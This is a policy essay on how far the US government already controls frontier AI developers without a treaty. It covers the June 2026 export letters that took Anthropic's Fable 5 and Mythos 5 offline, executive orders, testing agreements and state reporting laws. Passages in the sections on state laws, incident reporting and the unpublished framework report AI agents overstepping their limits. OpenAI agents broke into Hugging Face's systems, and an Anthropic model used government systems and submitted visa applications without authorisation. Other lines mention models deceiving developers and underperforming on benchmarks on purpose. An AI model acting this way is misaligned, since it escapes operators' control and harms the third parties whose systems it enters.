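# How much control governments already hold over frontier AI developers without a treaty

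## What it means for a government to control a developer

Governments can already change what the makers of the most capable AI models do without relying on an international AI treaty. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, barring all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic announced the same day that it was switching both off for every customer (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter.

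How much control does a letter like that amount to? If states can already do this much, a treaty on AI might move power from companies to governments, or it might mostly formalize powers that governments already have.

Frontier developers train models at or near the highest capability of the day. Most of them have their headquarters in the United States. In December 2026, Trump administration officials met six firms that had signed the administration's accord on AI safety controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and the chip designer Nvidia, which is close to a complete list of the American industry. China has the other large group, which includes DeepSeek and Alibaba. A developer's home government is the government of the country where it has its headquarters and most of its staff. That government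 can reach the developer's people, offices and bank accounts, while a foreign government can often reach little more than its sales.

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law, whatever the document is called. This follows the definition in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which UNEP, the UN's environment programme, reproduces. The American accord is not a treaty, because companies signed it. Nor is a declaration that states deliberately leave without legal force, such as the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. Because a treaty binds states, it applies to a company only through the domestic law that carries it out.

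### Four things "control" can mean

A government may *know* what a company is doing. It may *veto* something the company wants to do, or *direct* it to do something it otherwise wouldn't. Or it may *own* all or part of the company.

The European Union's AI Act gives the EU's AI Office the first kind of power. The office can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and run its own evaluations. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, says these powers have a published statutory basis. The June letter was a veto. The standard American example of direction is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president put government orders ahead of a firm's other customers. US officials have discussed ownership more than they have pursued it. RUSI notes that President Trump and other officials have spoken favourably of taking stakes in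 AI companies, after the government took 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, but a stake that size is far from enough to run a company.

A regulator can know everything about a model and have no power to stop its release. An official can also block a release while knowing little about the model. Anthropic made this complaint in June, saying that the government's letter gave no specifics of the security concern behind it. A veto can also turn into direction, because once a company needs a licence to serve its customers, the licensing office can decide which customers to allow. By the end of June, the Commerce Department was choosing customers as well as blocking them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note from that time, reports that the department had authorised release to specific trusted partners.

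### Power in reserve, and power without a legal order

Governments leave most of their powers unused most of the time, so a measure of their control depends heavily on how it counts unused powers. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) discusses a definition by the political theorist Brian Barry, who took an actor's power to be the ability to overcome resistance, whether or not resistance ever comes. He used "luck" to mean the chance of getting what you want without trying. Suppose a government wants a developer to test its models for hacking skills, and the developer would have done so anyway. On Barry's account, the government has been lucky, and the outcome is no evidence of its power.

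Lukes and Haglund think this excuses the powerful too easily. They argue that luck is a poor explanation when outcomes repeatedly match someone's interests, because sustaining the match requires lasting inequality of power, and that such power often works indirectly, without open opposition. Both points apply to AI companies. A developer that tests its models because it expects to be ordered to if it doesn't is responding to power, and from outside it looks just like one that tests out of conviction.

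Refusals are the best evidence for telling them apart, but they are rare. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays an account of one in June from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. He says the administration first asked Anthropic to fix a flaw in Fable's safeguards or withdraw the model. Anthropic declined, and the letter followed. Anthropic disputes how serious the flaw was, but it stopped selling the model after the letter, and it does not dispute that it had wanted to continue.

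A government can also get its way without issuing an order. In July 2026 two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of the CNBC story, adds that the administration had asked OpenAI to restrict access to its GPT-5.6 model. In the same story a White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases. Both this denial and the account in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) can be accurate, because the official was describing who formally approves releases and Constantin was describing who decides. Legal authority is a right to command that a court would enforce. Influence is whatever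 else makes a company go along, such as contracts it hopes to win or an order it hopes to avoid. Influence can be just as effective in the short term, but it gives the company nothing to appeal against and the next administration no rule to inherit.

### Command and reach

The sociologist Michael Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, distinguishes two senses in which a state can be strong. *Despotic power* is the range of things that rulers can do "without routine, institutionalised negotiation" with groups outside the state. *Infrastructural power* is the capacity to penetrate society and carry out decisions across the territory. A state can have much of one and little of the other, which explains why it can look both overbearing and feeble. Mann illustrates despotic power with the Red Queen, who can shout "off with his head" and be obeyed at once, provided the person is at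 hand. Historical emperors had a lot of this power but had trouble reaching anyone out of sight. A modern democracy has little despotic power, but it has enough infrastructural power to tax nearly everyone's wages at source.

Crossing the two dimensions gives Mann four ideal types:

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal | Bureaucratic |
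| **High despotic power** | Imperial | Authoritarian |

Mann places today's capitalist democracies close to the bureaucratic type, strong against individuals but weak against dominant groups. He also suspects a trade-off in authoritarian states. He writes that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably lost some reach by ruling through command, and that neither mobilised its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did.

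The June letter fits the democratic pattern badly. Commerce acted without public consultation, and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the move and did not need to, as S&P Global (2026) reported. That is close to despotic power in Mann's sense, though Commerce claimed legal authority for it. Infrastructural power was weaker. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality and the state had no system for carrying out the order either, so the restriction became a shutdown for all users. The warning about the flaw had also come from another company, reportedly Amazon, according to Rozenshtein. One episode is a small basis for a general view of the American state, but it suggests that the power to give orders should be assessed separately from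 the capacity to carry them out, since a government may be able to stop a model in an evening without being able to supervise one over the long term.

### Statutes, executive orders and letters

In the United States, how long a power lasts depends heavily on its legal form. A statute is the most durable because, unless a court strikes it down, only a later act of Congress can change it.

An executive order is a written directive from the president. According to *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), a Congressional Research Service guide, an order has legal force only if it draws on the president's own constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated. Courts still use a scheme that Justice Robert Jackson set out in 1952, when the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. A president's authority is strongest when Congress has authorised the action,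 uncertain when Congress has been silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress. Jackson placed the seizure in the last category because Congress had created procedures for seizing plants and Truman had used none of them.

Judges defer more to the government when Congress has delegated broadly and the subject is national security. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld restrictions on travellers from several countries under an immigration statute that it said "exudes deference to the President in every clause". Export controls also concern national security, so a developer challenging one might face similar deference. The statute still has to cover what the government did, and *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay, casts doubt on whether sending a prompt to a model and reading the reply counts as an export.

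Executive orders are easy to undo. In 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered that most federal contracts require employers to post a notice telling workers they need not belong to a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in 1993, George W. Bush restored the requirement in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009. Orders also usually address officials, and a president who wants one to bind a private company usually needs a statute that authorizes it. The June 2026 executive order on advanced AI therefore asks developers to provide an early look at their models voluntarily.

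Agency letters are at the other end of the scale. The most important for AI is the *is-informed letter*, in which the Commerce Department confidentially tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter applies regulations that Commerce writes under the Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed in 2018. The licence requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally needs. Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes fairly regular use of such letters to restrict semiconductor exports to China. Commerce also sends milder letters. CM Trade Law's *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024) lists four types of notice, and a recipient may have to resolve warning signs about a foreign customer, apply for a licence, or both.

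Commerce can act faster by letter than by rule, but it may treat companies less evenly. In 2022 it sent is-informed letters to chip companies before it issued the general rule. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) quotes a trade lawyer who complained that the items in these letters are not on any public control list and that companies do not get equal treatment. Commerce can also withdraw a letter quickly. It lifted the controls on Fable and Mythos on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them, according to a company notice reposted by Willison (2026), a software developer.

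Regulations sit in between. The Biden administration wrote one that put model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, on the export control list, and Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025. A president can also keep regulations in force after their statute lapses. When the older export statute, passed in 1979, lapsed, presidents did this by executive order under an emergency-powers law, as the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) records.

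### Judging a power

Six questions separate a power that works from one that exists mainly on paper:

1. What can the government make the developer do?
2. Under which authority?
3. How fast does it work?
4. Has a government used it, and what happened?
5. Did it survive the courts and a change of policy?
6. Which developers escape it?

Speed is a separate measure of control because models spread quickly. Fable had been on sale for three days when the letter arrived, and a government that first needed a year of rulemaking could not have acted until long after the launch.

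Answering only the second question, by counting statutes, can overstate or understate a government's control over AI developers. Dowding discusses a similar mistake, Peter Morriss's "vehicle fallacy", which reduces power to the resources that someone holds, though Dowding doubts that this is always an error. The export control statute had been in force for almost eight years before anyone used it to cut off access to a model, so a reader who saw it on a list in 2025 would have learned little about whether it worked. Yet a careful lawyer in early 2026 might have left this power off the list. Export controls had not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet, and in January the House passed a bill to extend them that far. Commerce sent its letter without waiting for the bill to become law, and the models went offline.

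Anthropic's compliance is also weak evidence about other developers. Anthropic can turn off its models because they run on servers it controls or rents, but a developer that publishes its weights cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. RUSI notes that Alibaba's Qwen, a Chinese family of open models, was the most downloaded on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Only one American company received the letter, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on models with comparable hacking abilities.

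A company's consent is the hardest evidence of government control to interpret, because the company may have agreed under pressure or because it wanted to. The signatories of the American accord, for instance, agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026. Observers often take such agreements as a sign that the government was too weak to order them. But RUSI says of the voluntary early look at new models that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded", and a company that has watched a rival lose two products in an evening has reason to volunteer. Companies also volunteer for reasons of their own, and those agreements show little about what would happen if the companies changed their minds. RUSI notes that a close relationship with the government can bring contracts and an edge over competitors. And Anthropic, while objecting to the June letter, said that the government should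 be able to block unsafe releases through a fair statutory process.

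## Finding out what a developer is building

From October 2023 to January 2025, the US government could require companies to report when they were training a very large AI model. Since then, it has mostly had to ask. The companies have mostly agreed, and the government now has access to models from more developers than it did in 2024. But the companies choose what to show, and how much they show may depend on what they expect to happen if they refuse.

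### The 2023 reporting order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. He based its reporting rules on Title VII of the Defense Production Act, which lets a president collect information from industry. The Commerce Department had long used that title to survey companies that supply the military. Anyone who wilfully refuses to answer risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. An AI company could easily pay the fine, but prison is a serious penalty for an executive.

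Under the order, developers of the largest models had to report on an ongoing basis. Their reports had to cover their current and planned training runs and how they protected them from intruders; who owned and held the model weights and how they guarded them; and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. Companies with very large computing clusters also had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had.

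The government used this power. In January 2024 the administration was ready to start collecting safety-test results, according to *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024). Critics objected that Congress had written the act to secure defence production, not to supervise software, but no court ruled on the objection before the order ended.

### How much computing is 10^26 operations?

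The order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip when Biden signed the order. Chips lose time waiting for data and for each other, so suppose the company gets 40% of that peak:

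100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

With 10,000 chips the same run would take more than nine months. The order also set a separate threshold for clusters, a peak of 10^20 operations a second, which equals the combined peak of 100,000 of these chips. So the cluster rule covered roughly the clusters that could cross the model threshold within a month.

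That overlap was useful because an outsider cannot count the operations in a training run. The government has to take the company's word for the number or estimate it from the hardware, and a data centre of that size is much harder to hide than what is running inside it.

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that also runs export controls, proposed a rule to make the reporting quarterly. Companies would have had to declare any run above the threshold that they were conducting or planned to start within six months, and then answer the bureau's questions within 30 days. Declaring planned runs mattered because a company could start and finish a 29-day run between two quarterly reports.

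A threshold of this kind measures the effort that goes into training, which is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. A developer that finds a more efficient way to train can build an equally capable model that falls below the threshold. The advantage is that a company can work out for itself, before it starts training, whether the rule applies.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the bureau never finalised its rule. The revocation ended the government's routine access to information about training runs, and it didn't require a vote in Congress. It did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could make the same demand as long as Congress keeps renewing the act.

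### Agreements to test models

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a testing agreement with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that sets technical standards. The agreements stayed in place after the change of president. According to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, they gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. They did not provide for publishing the results and did not cover the other frontier developers.

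Some of the others joined on 5 May 2026, when the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the companies cooperated partly to avoid "more draconian steps". Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported that the White House was then preparing an executive order on AI security, and that nobody outside the White House knew whether it would make testing compulsory.

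Unlike the 2023 reports, an agreement lets the government's own testers run the model, so the government need not rely on the company's summary of its own tests. But the reports would have covered training that a company had only planned, while testers have to wait until the model exists and the company hands it over.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that voluntary testing is enough. It says developers could share models with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release, which would give the government time to find threats and respond without any new law. It also warns that whichever administration inherited a mandatory checkpoint would use it as a political tool. That is a serious worry, but voluntary testing depends on a testing office that can finish in a few weeks.

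That office is small. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story from November 2026, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The office started as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since.

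The centre has also stopped publishing its assessments of models, and in August Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees or the industry could now get findings softened, while others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and attention. Either way, people outside the government have little way to check what the tests find.

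### The June 2026 order, step by step

Trump signed his own order, number 14409, on 2 June 2026. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the full text, and the part about frontier models is barely a page long. It sets up a process with four steps:

1. Security and economic agencies develop a classified benchmark for a model's cyber capabilities, and they set the score at which the process applies.
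2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a particular model reaches that level. A model that does is a *covered frontier model*.
3. Its developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the date on which it plans to release the model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose together which trusted partners get early access.

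The order then states that nothing in its section on frontier models should be read to authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The order caps the government's access at 30 days but sets no minimum, so a developer could offer two days and still meet its terms. The 30 days also end when the model goes to partners, which can be long before it goes on sale. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to its Mythos model in April and widened that to about 200 on the day Trump signed the order, according to a law firm's note on Mondaq. Under the new process, the government would have had access before the first 50 organisations did.

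The order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, whereas Biden's order had a special threshold for biological models. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. This order also gives the government no power to delay a release if it finds something alarming during its 30 days, so officials would have to persuade the developer or find another law to use.

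Developers also have less certainty about their status than in 2023, when they could work it out with the arithmetic above. Now they have to ask the NSA, which applies a secret test with a secret threshold. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) warned that developers would have little ability to challenge a finding, because the record behind it is classified and the order defines no standard for it. The order promises to protect companies' trade secrets, but it also states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company could not sue under the order if an agency leaked those secrets.

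### From 90 days to 30

An earlier draft of the executive order had a longer window. *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (Srivastava, 2026) reported for Reuters that companies might share their models with agencies up to 90 days before public launch. In late May the White House seemed ready to sign the order and had invited top AI executives, but it abruptly postponed the order, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The version Trump signed less than two weeks later was nearly identical except for the shorter window.

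Industry had pushed for the cut. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, notes that some industry officials wanted 14 days. The note on Mondaq describes the 30 days as a compromise between officials who cared most about national security and those who opposed regulation. Both accounts could be true, since the companies had allies inside the administration. The companies seem to have gotten much of what they asked for, but the public record does not show whose objection stopped the first draft, so it does not establish that they dictated the result.

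The cut from 90 days to 30 may also be smaller than it looks. If Reuters described the draft correctly, the 90 days ended at public launch, whereas the 30 days end when the first partners get the model. If a model spends two months with partners before it goes on sale, the government would first see it at about the same time under either version.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official confirmed to CBS that the framework was final and that industry would meet officials to discuss it the next day, but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

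The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a think-tank analyst asks which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops a developer from sharing a model with other governments. If it does, that would matter a great deal abroad, because Britain's testing institute also depends on developers for models.

One reason to keep the benchmark secret is that a developer that knew the exact tasks could train its model to fail them on purpose. Another is that the tasks might reveal which weaknesses the NSA looks for. Neither is an obvious reason to hide the rest of the framework, such as how a company applies, how long an answer takes, or how officials choose trusted partners. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller developers were unhappy, and that critics feared Washington was "quietly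 deciding who gets a head start in the AI race". The large developers were at the August meeting, but start-ups that weren't there can't prepare for rules they have never read.

### GPT-5.6 and the claim that this is licensing

OpenAI had planned to open its GPT-5.6 model to everyone on 26 June 2026. Instead it gave a small group of partners a preview and told the government who they were. It said in its announcement that it had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand and was limiting the launch at their request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" in a post the same day. Twelve days later Axios reported that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch.

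*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article also by Conner and published by the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, quotes all of these statements and concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. It concedes that no single step amounts to licensing and bases its argument on the sequence. On 2 June the order promised there would be no licences. Ten days later the government used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline, and two weeks after that OpenAI agreed to a restriction it plainly did not want.

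A law firm writing in the National Law Review interprets the order the opposite way, as an "explicit prohibition" on mandatory licensing that leaves developers free to release what they like. Its note covers only the order, not what happened to GPT-5.6.

Both sides overstate what the disclaimer does. It states that one section of the order does not authorise licensing, but it does not forbid licensing under another law, and a later section preserves whatever authority agencies already have. So the export controls on Anthropic were consistent with the disclaimer, although the Center for American Progress suggests otherwise, and the disclaimer did not protect Anthropic or anyone else.

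In an ordinary licensing system, a law forbids an activity without permission, an official grants or refuses permission, and anyone who goes ahead without it faces a penalty. In OpenAI's case, an official gave permission and the company could imagine a penalty after what had happened to Anthropic, but no law required the permission. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed a permit system without a statute, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. That is probably right about a formal system, but a court can only block something if somebody sues, and OpenAI had agreed to the delay.

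Altman's post strongly suggests that OpenAI would not have held the model back without the request, though the company may have had its own reasons to agree and twelve days is a short delay. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by the geopolitical risk firm Stratfor, also describes OpenAI as acting under pressure from the administration.

"Licensing in fact" therefore describes the position of the leading American developers in the summer of 2026 better than "free to release" does. Evidence for any broader claim is thin, because it comes from two companies in one month, before the framework was finished. The process OpenAI went through also lacked much of what makes a licence tolerable to a company, such as published criteria and a deadline for the decision. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called it an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in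 remarks to Politico relayed by PYMNTS. He blamed a lack of preparation, saying that officials who had dismissed the risks had not hired the experts they would need to judge a model.

This kind of pressure also gets the government information. A company that wants officials to approve a release has to show them what it has built, as OpenAI did before its preview. But it doesn't need to show them a model it keeps for its own use, and a developer may use its strongest system for its own research for months before selling it, if it ever does.

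### What the states can compel

Some of the missing duties exist in state law. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, uses the same threshold as Biden's order, 10^26 operations, and puts most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. Every three months they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of the risks from using models internally. This is the closest American law comes to giving a government information about unreleased models, though the company writes both the assessments and the summary.

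California law gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to owe it. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, so the state may hear about problems the company would rather keep quiet.

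New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, targets the same large developers and gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315.

A break-in in July 2026 exposed a gap in these laws. During a test, OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the computers of Hugging Face. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) found that the state laws did not cover the break-in. Under California's law, loss of control over a model is an incident if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk is also an incident, and the law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of a billion dollars in damage. A model that deceives its developer to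 get around its controls counts if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in at another company that hurts nobody can therefore fall outside the definition.

State laws may not last either. The Trump administration wants federal law to override them and has issued executive orders aimed at halting state regulation of AI, though an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them with its own reporting requirement, the government would know less than it does now.

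### A mandate without a penalty

In October 2026 the White House tried to fill the gap in incident reporting with an announcement. Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models had used government systems without authorisation. The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded by declaring that every AI company must report and fix such incidents, and that this was a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) broke the news on 9 October in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The declaration named no penalty or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

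A week after the government told companies that they must report, three federal agencies published ten practices for handling incidents while training and testing AI. The agencies call the practices voluntary and ask companies to share information about "control incidents" with CAISSI and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

The practices are still useful, because they define what a company would be reporting. In a control incident, an AI agent takes a significant action that nobody instructed it to take and that breaks the limits its operator set. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which someone attacks a computer system, a control incident originates with the AI system itself. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that the definition excludes cases where an attacker has hijacked the agent.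 The agencies also want reports of near-misses, events that could foreseeably have become incidents but didn't. Aviation regulators have long collected such reports, since near-misses are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes. A developer has a strong incentive not to report near-misses unless it trusts the government not to use the reports against it.

### Bills in Congress

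A statute could settle whether reporting is compulsory, and several proposals were pending in December 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, H.R. 6356, would require companies to evaluate certain AI systems before deploying them. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, still a discussion draft when the Congressional Research Service described it in July, would set rules for transparency and for security testing of frontier models. Members of Congress have also introduced a Frontier Act and an AI Kill Switch Act, which the Center for American Progress regards as early attempts to give the government clear but limited powers over frontier models.

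Any of these bills that has not passed both chambers when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### What the government learns only from the company

No federal rule now requires a developer to tell the government before it starts a large training run. Officials can get a rough idea because big data centres need building permits and a lot of electricity, but they can't see whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one for customers. Federal law also doesn't require a developer to report what its strongest internal model can do or how well it protects the weights. A developer can run its own tests for dangerous abilities and show CAISI only a later version of the model. The companies that signed the administration's accord have promised a board committee to review their compliance by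 the end of January 2027, but the milestones CNA lists do not include sending the committee's findings to the government.

A government can depend on a developer to explain even an incident on the government's own computers. A model that Anthropic was testing applied for a visa through a public form on the State Department's website once in May 2026 and 19 times in August. The department processed none of the applications, and nobody broke into its systems. Anthropic told the department on 8 October that its model had submitted the applications.

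## Taking a released model off the market

Congress has never passed a law for recalling an AI model. When US officials decided in June 2026 that a model was too dangerous to stay on the market, they issued an order under export law, which limits what Americans may send abroad. Within hours, no customer could use the model. No court has decided whether the order was lawful, because the government withdrew it after 18 days.

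### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's fullest account of the episode, Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

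A letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. He told the company to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not, according to Bloomberg's report on the text, carried by NewsTimes as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reported that the requirement would last until Commerce sent another letter, and that Anthropic could apply for licences through the department's ordinary online portal.

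Lutnick had not formally banned anything, but the licence requirement took effect at once and Anthropic had no licence. The widely repeated claim that the company had 90 minutes to comply comes from a customer's court complaint, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Anthropic has said only that the order was immediate.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House signed the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked twelve questions about his authority and evidence, and wanted answers by 26 June.

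On that day Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter. Under its terms, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos to the organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the controls on Fable in place. Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, probably because Commerce could vet its users one by one, whereas anybody could sign up for Fable.

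Four days later, on 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models and announced it in a post on X, which Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes. Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos took longer to return to all its previous users. Commerce no longer required a licence, but Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for more of its US and foreign partners.

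### Why a ban on foreigners shut out Americans

When a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States, export law treats this as an export to the person's home country, because the person could take the knowledge back there. Lawyers call this a *deemed export*. For this purpose, a foreign national is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Lutnick's letter therefore covered a French engineer in San Francisco on a work visa, but not a French colleague with a green card.

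A manufacturer with a few hundred engineers can check their papers, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check the nationality of Fable's users in real time. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the model as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Many requests also reach a model through other companies' software, without anyone logging in to Anthropic. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told businesses to trace every internal tool that might pass requests to Fable, since a foreign employee using one could be receiving a deemed export. To obey the letter exactly, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationalities of its customers and their employees.

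American businesses that had built products on Fable also lost access to it, although the government did not object to Americans using it. They could switch to Anthropic's older models, which stayed available. But most of their contracts had no clause covering such an interruption, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. The interruption lasted eighteen days, which is longer than the brief outages for which software suppliers usually give credits but shorter than the long ones that let a customer cancel.

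The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned that restrictions of this kind could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that such a ban shuts most engineers at American labs out of their own best models, because up to 70% of the technical staff at leading labs are foreign-born. That overstates the effect, since foreign-born engineers include citizens and permanent residents, whom the letter did not cover. Lutnick's second letter then meant that, for four days, Anthropic's foreign employees could lawfully use Mythos but not Fable, the same model with more safeguards.

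### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets it require a company to get a licence for particular exports if there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick named that risk in the letter, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. He did not give the facts behind it.

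Both provisions require an export of something the regulations cover. The regulations cover "technology", which means information necessary for developing, producing or using some other item. A blueprint for a jet engine is an example. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick never identified the item for which Fable or Mythos would be the necessary information. Rozenshtein thinks model weights fit the definition better, but Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. They send a question over the internet and get an answer.

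For years Commerce had told companies that this kind of use was not an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said foreigners may use software remotely without a licence as long as they do not receive the underlying technology or source code. Companies relied on those opinions, and Commerce still had them on its website when it wrote to Anthropic. In a 2016 rule, it added that potential access to a technology alone is not a "release" of it, and a deemed export requires a release.

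The House also seems to have thought that Commerce lacked this power, since the bill it passed in January, the Remote Access Security Act, would grant that power. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that Commerce needs new authority. The bill alone is weak evidence, because legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove a doubt, and this one is still pending. It is more persuasive alongside three opinions in which Commerce had read the law the same way.

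Commerce could reply, as the Harvard Law Review essay explains, that using a model might amount to a release of the technology if enough use lets a rival copy the model's abilities. A rival can do this through *distillation*, which means sending the model an enormous number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic would have difficulty dismissing this argument because it has often accused DeepSeek and other foreign labs of distillation.

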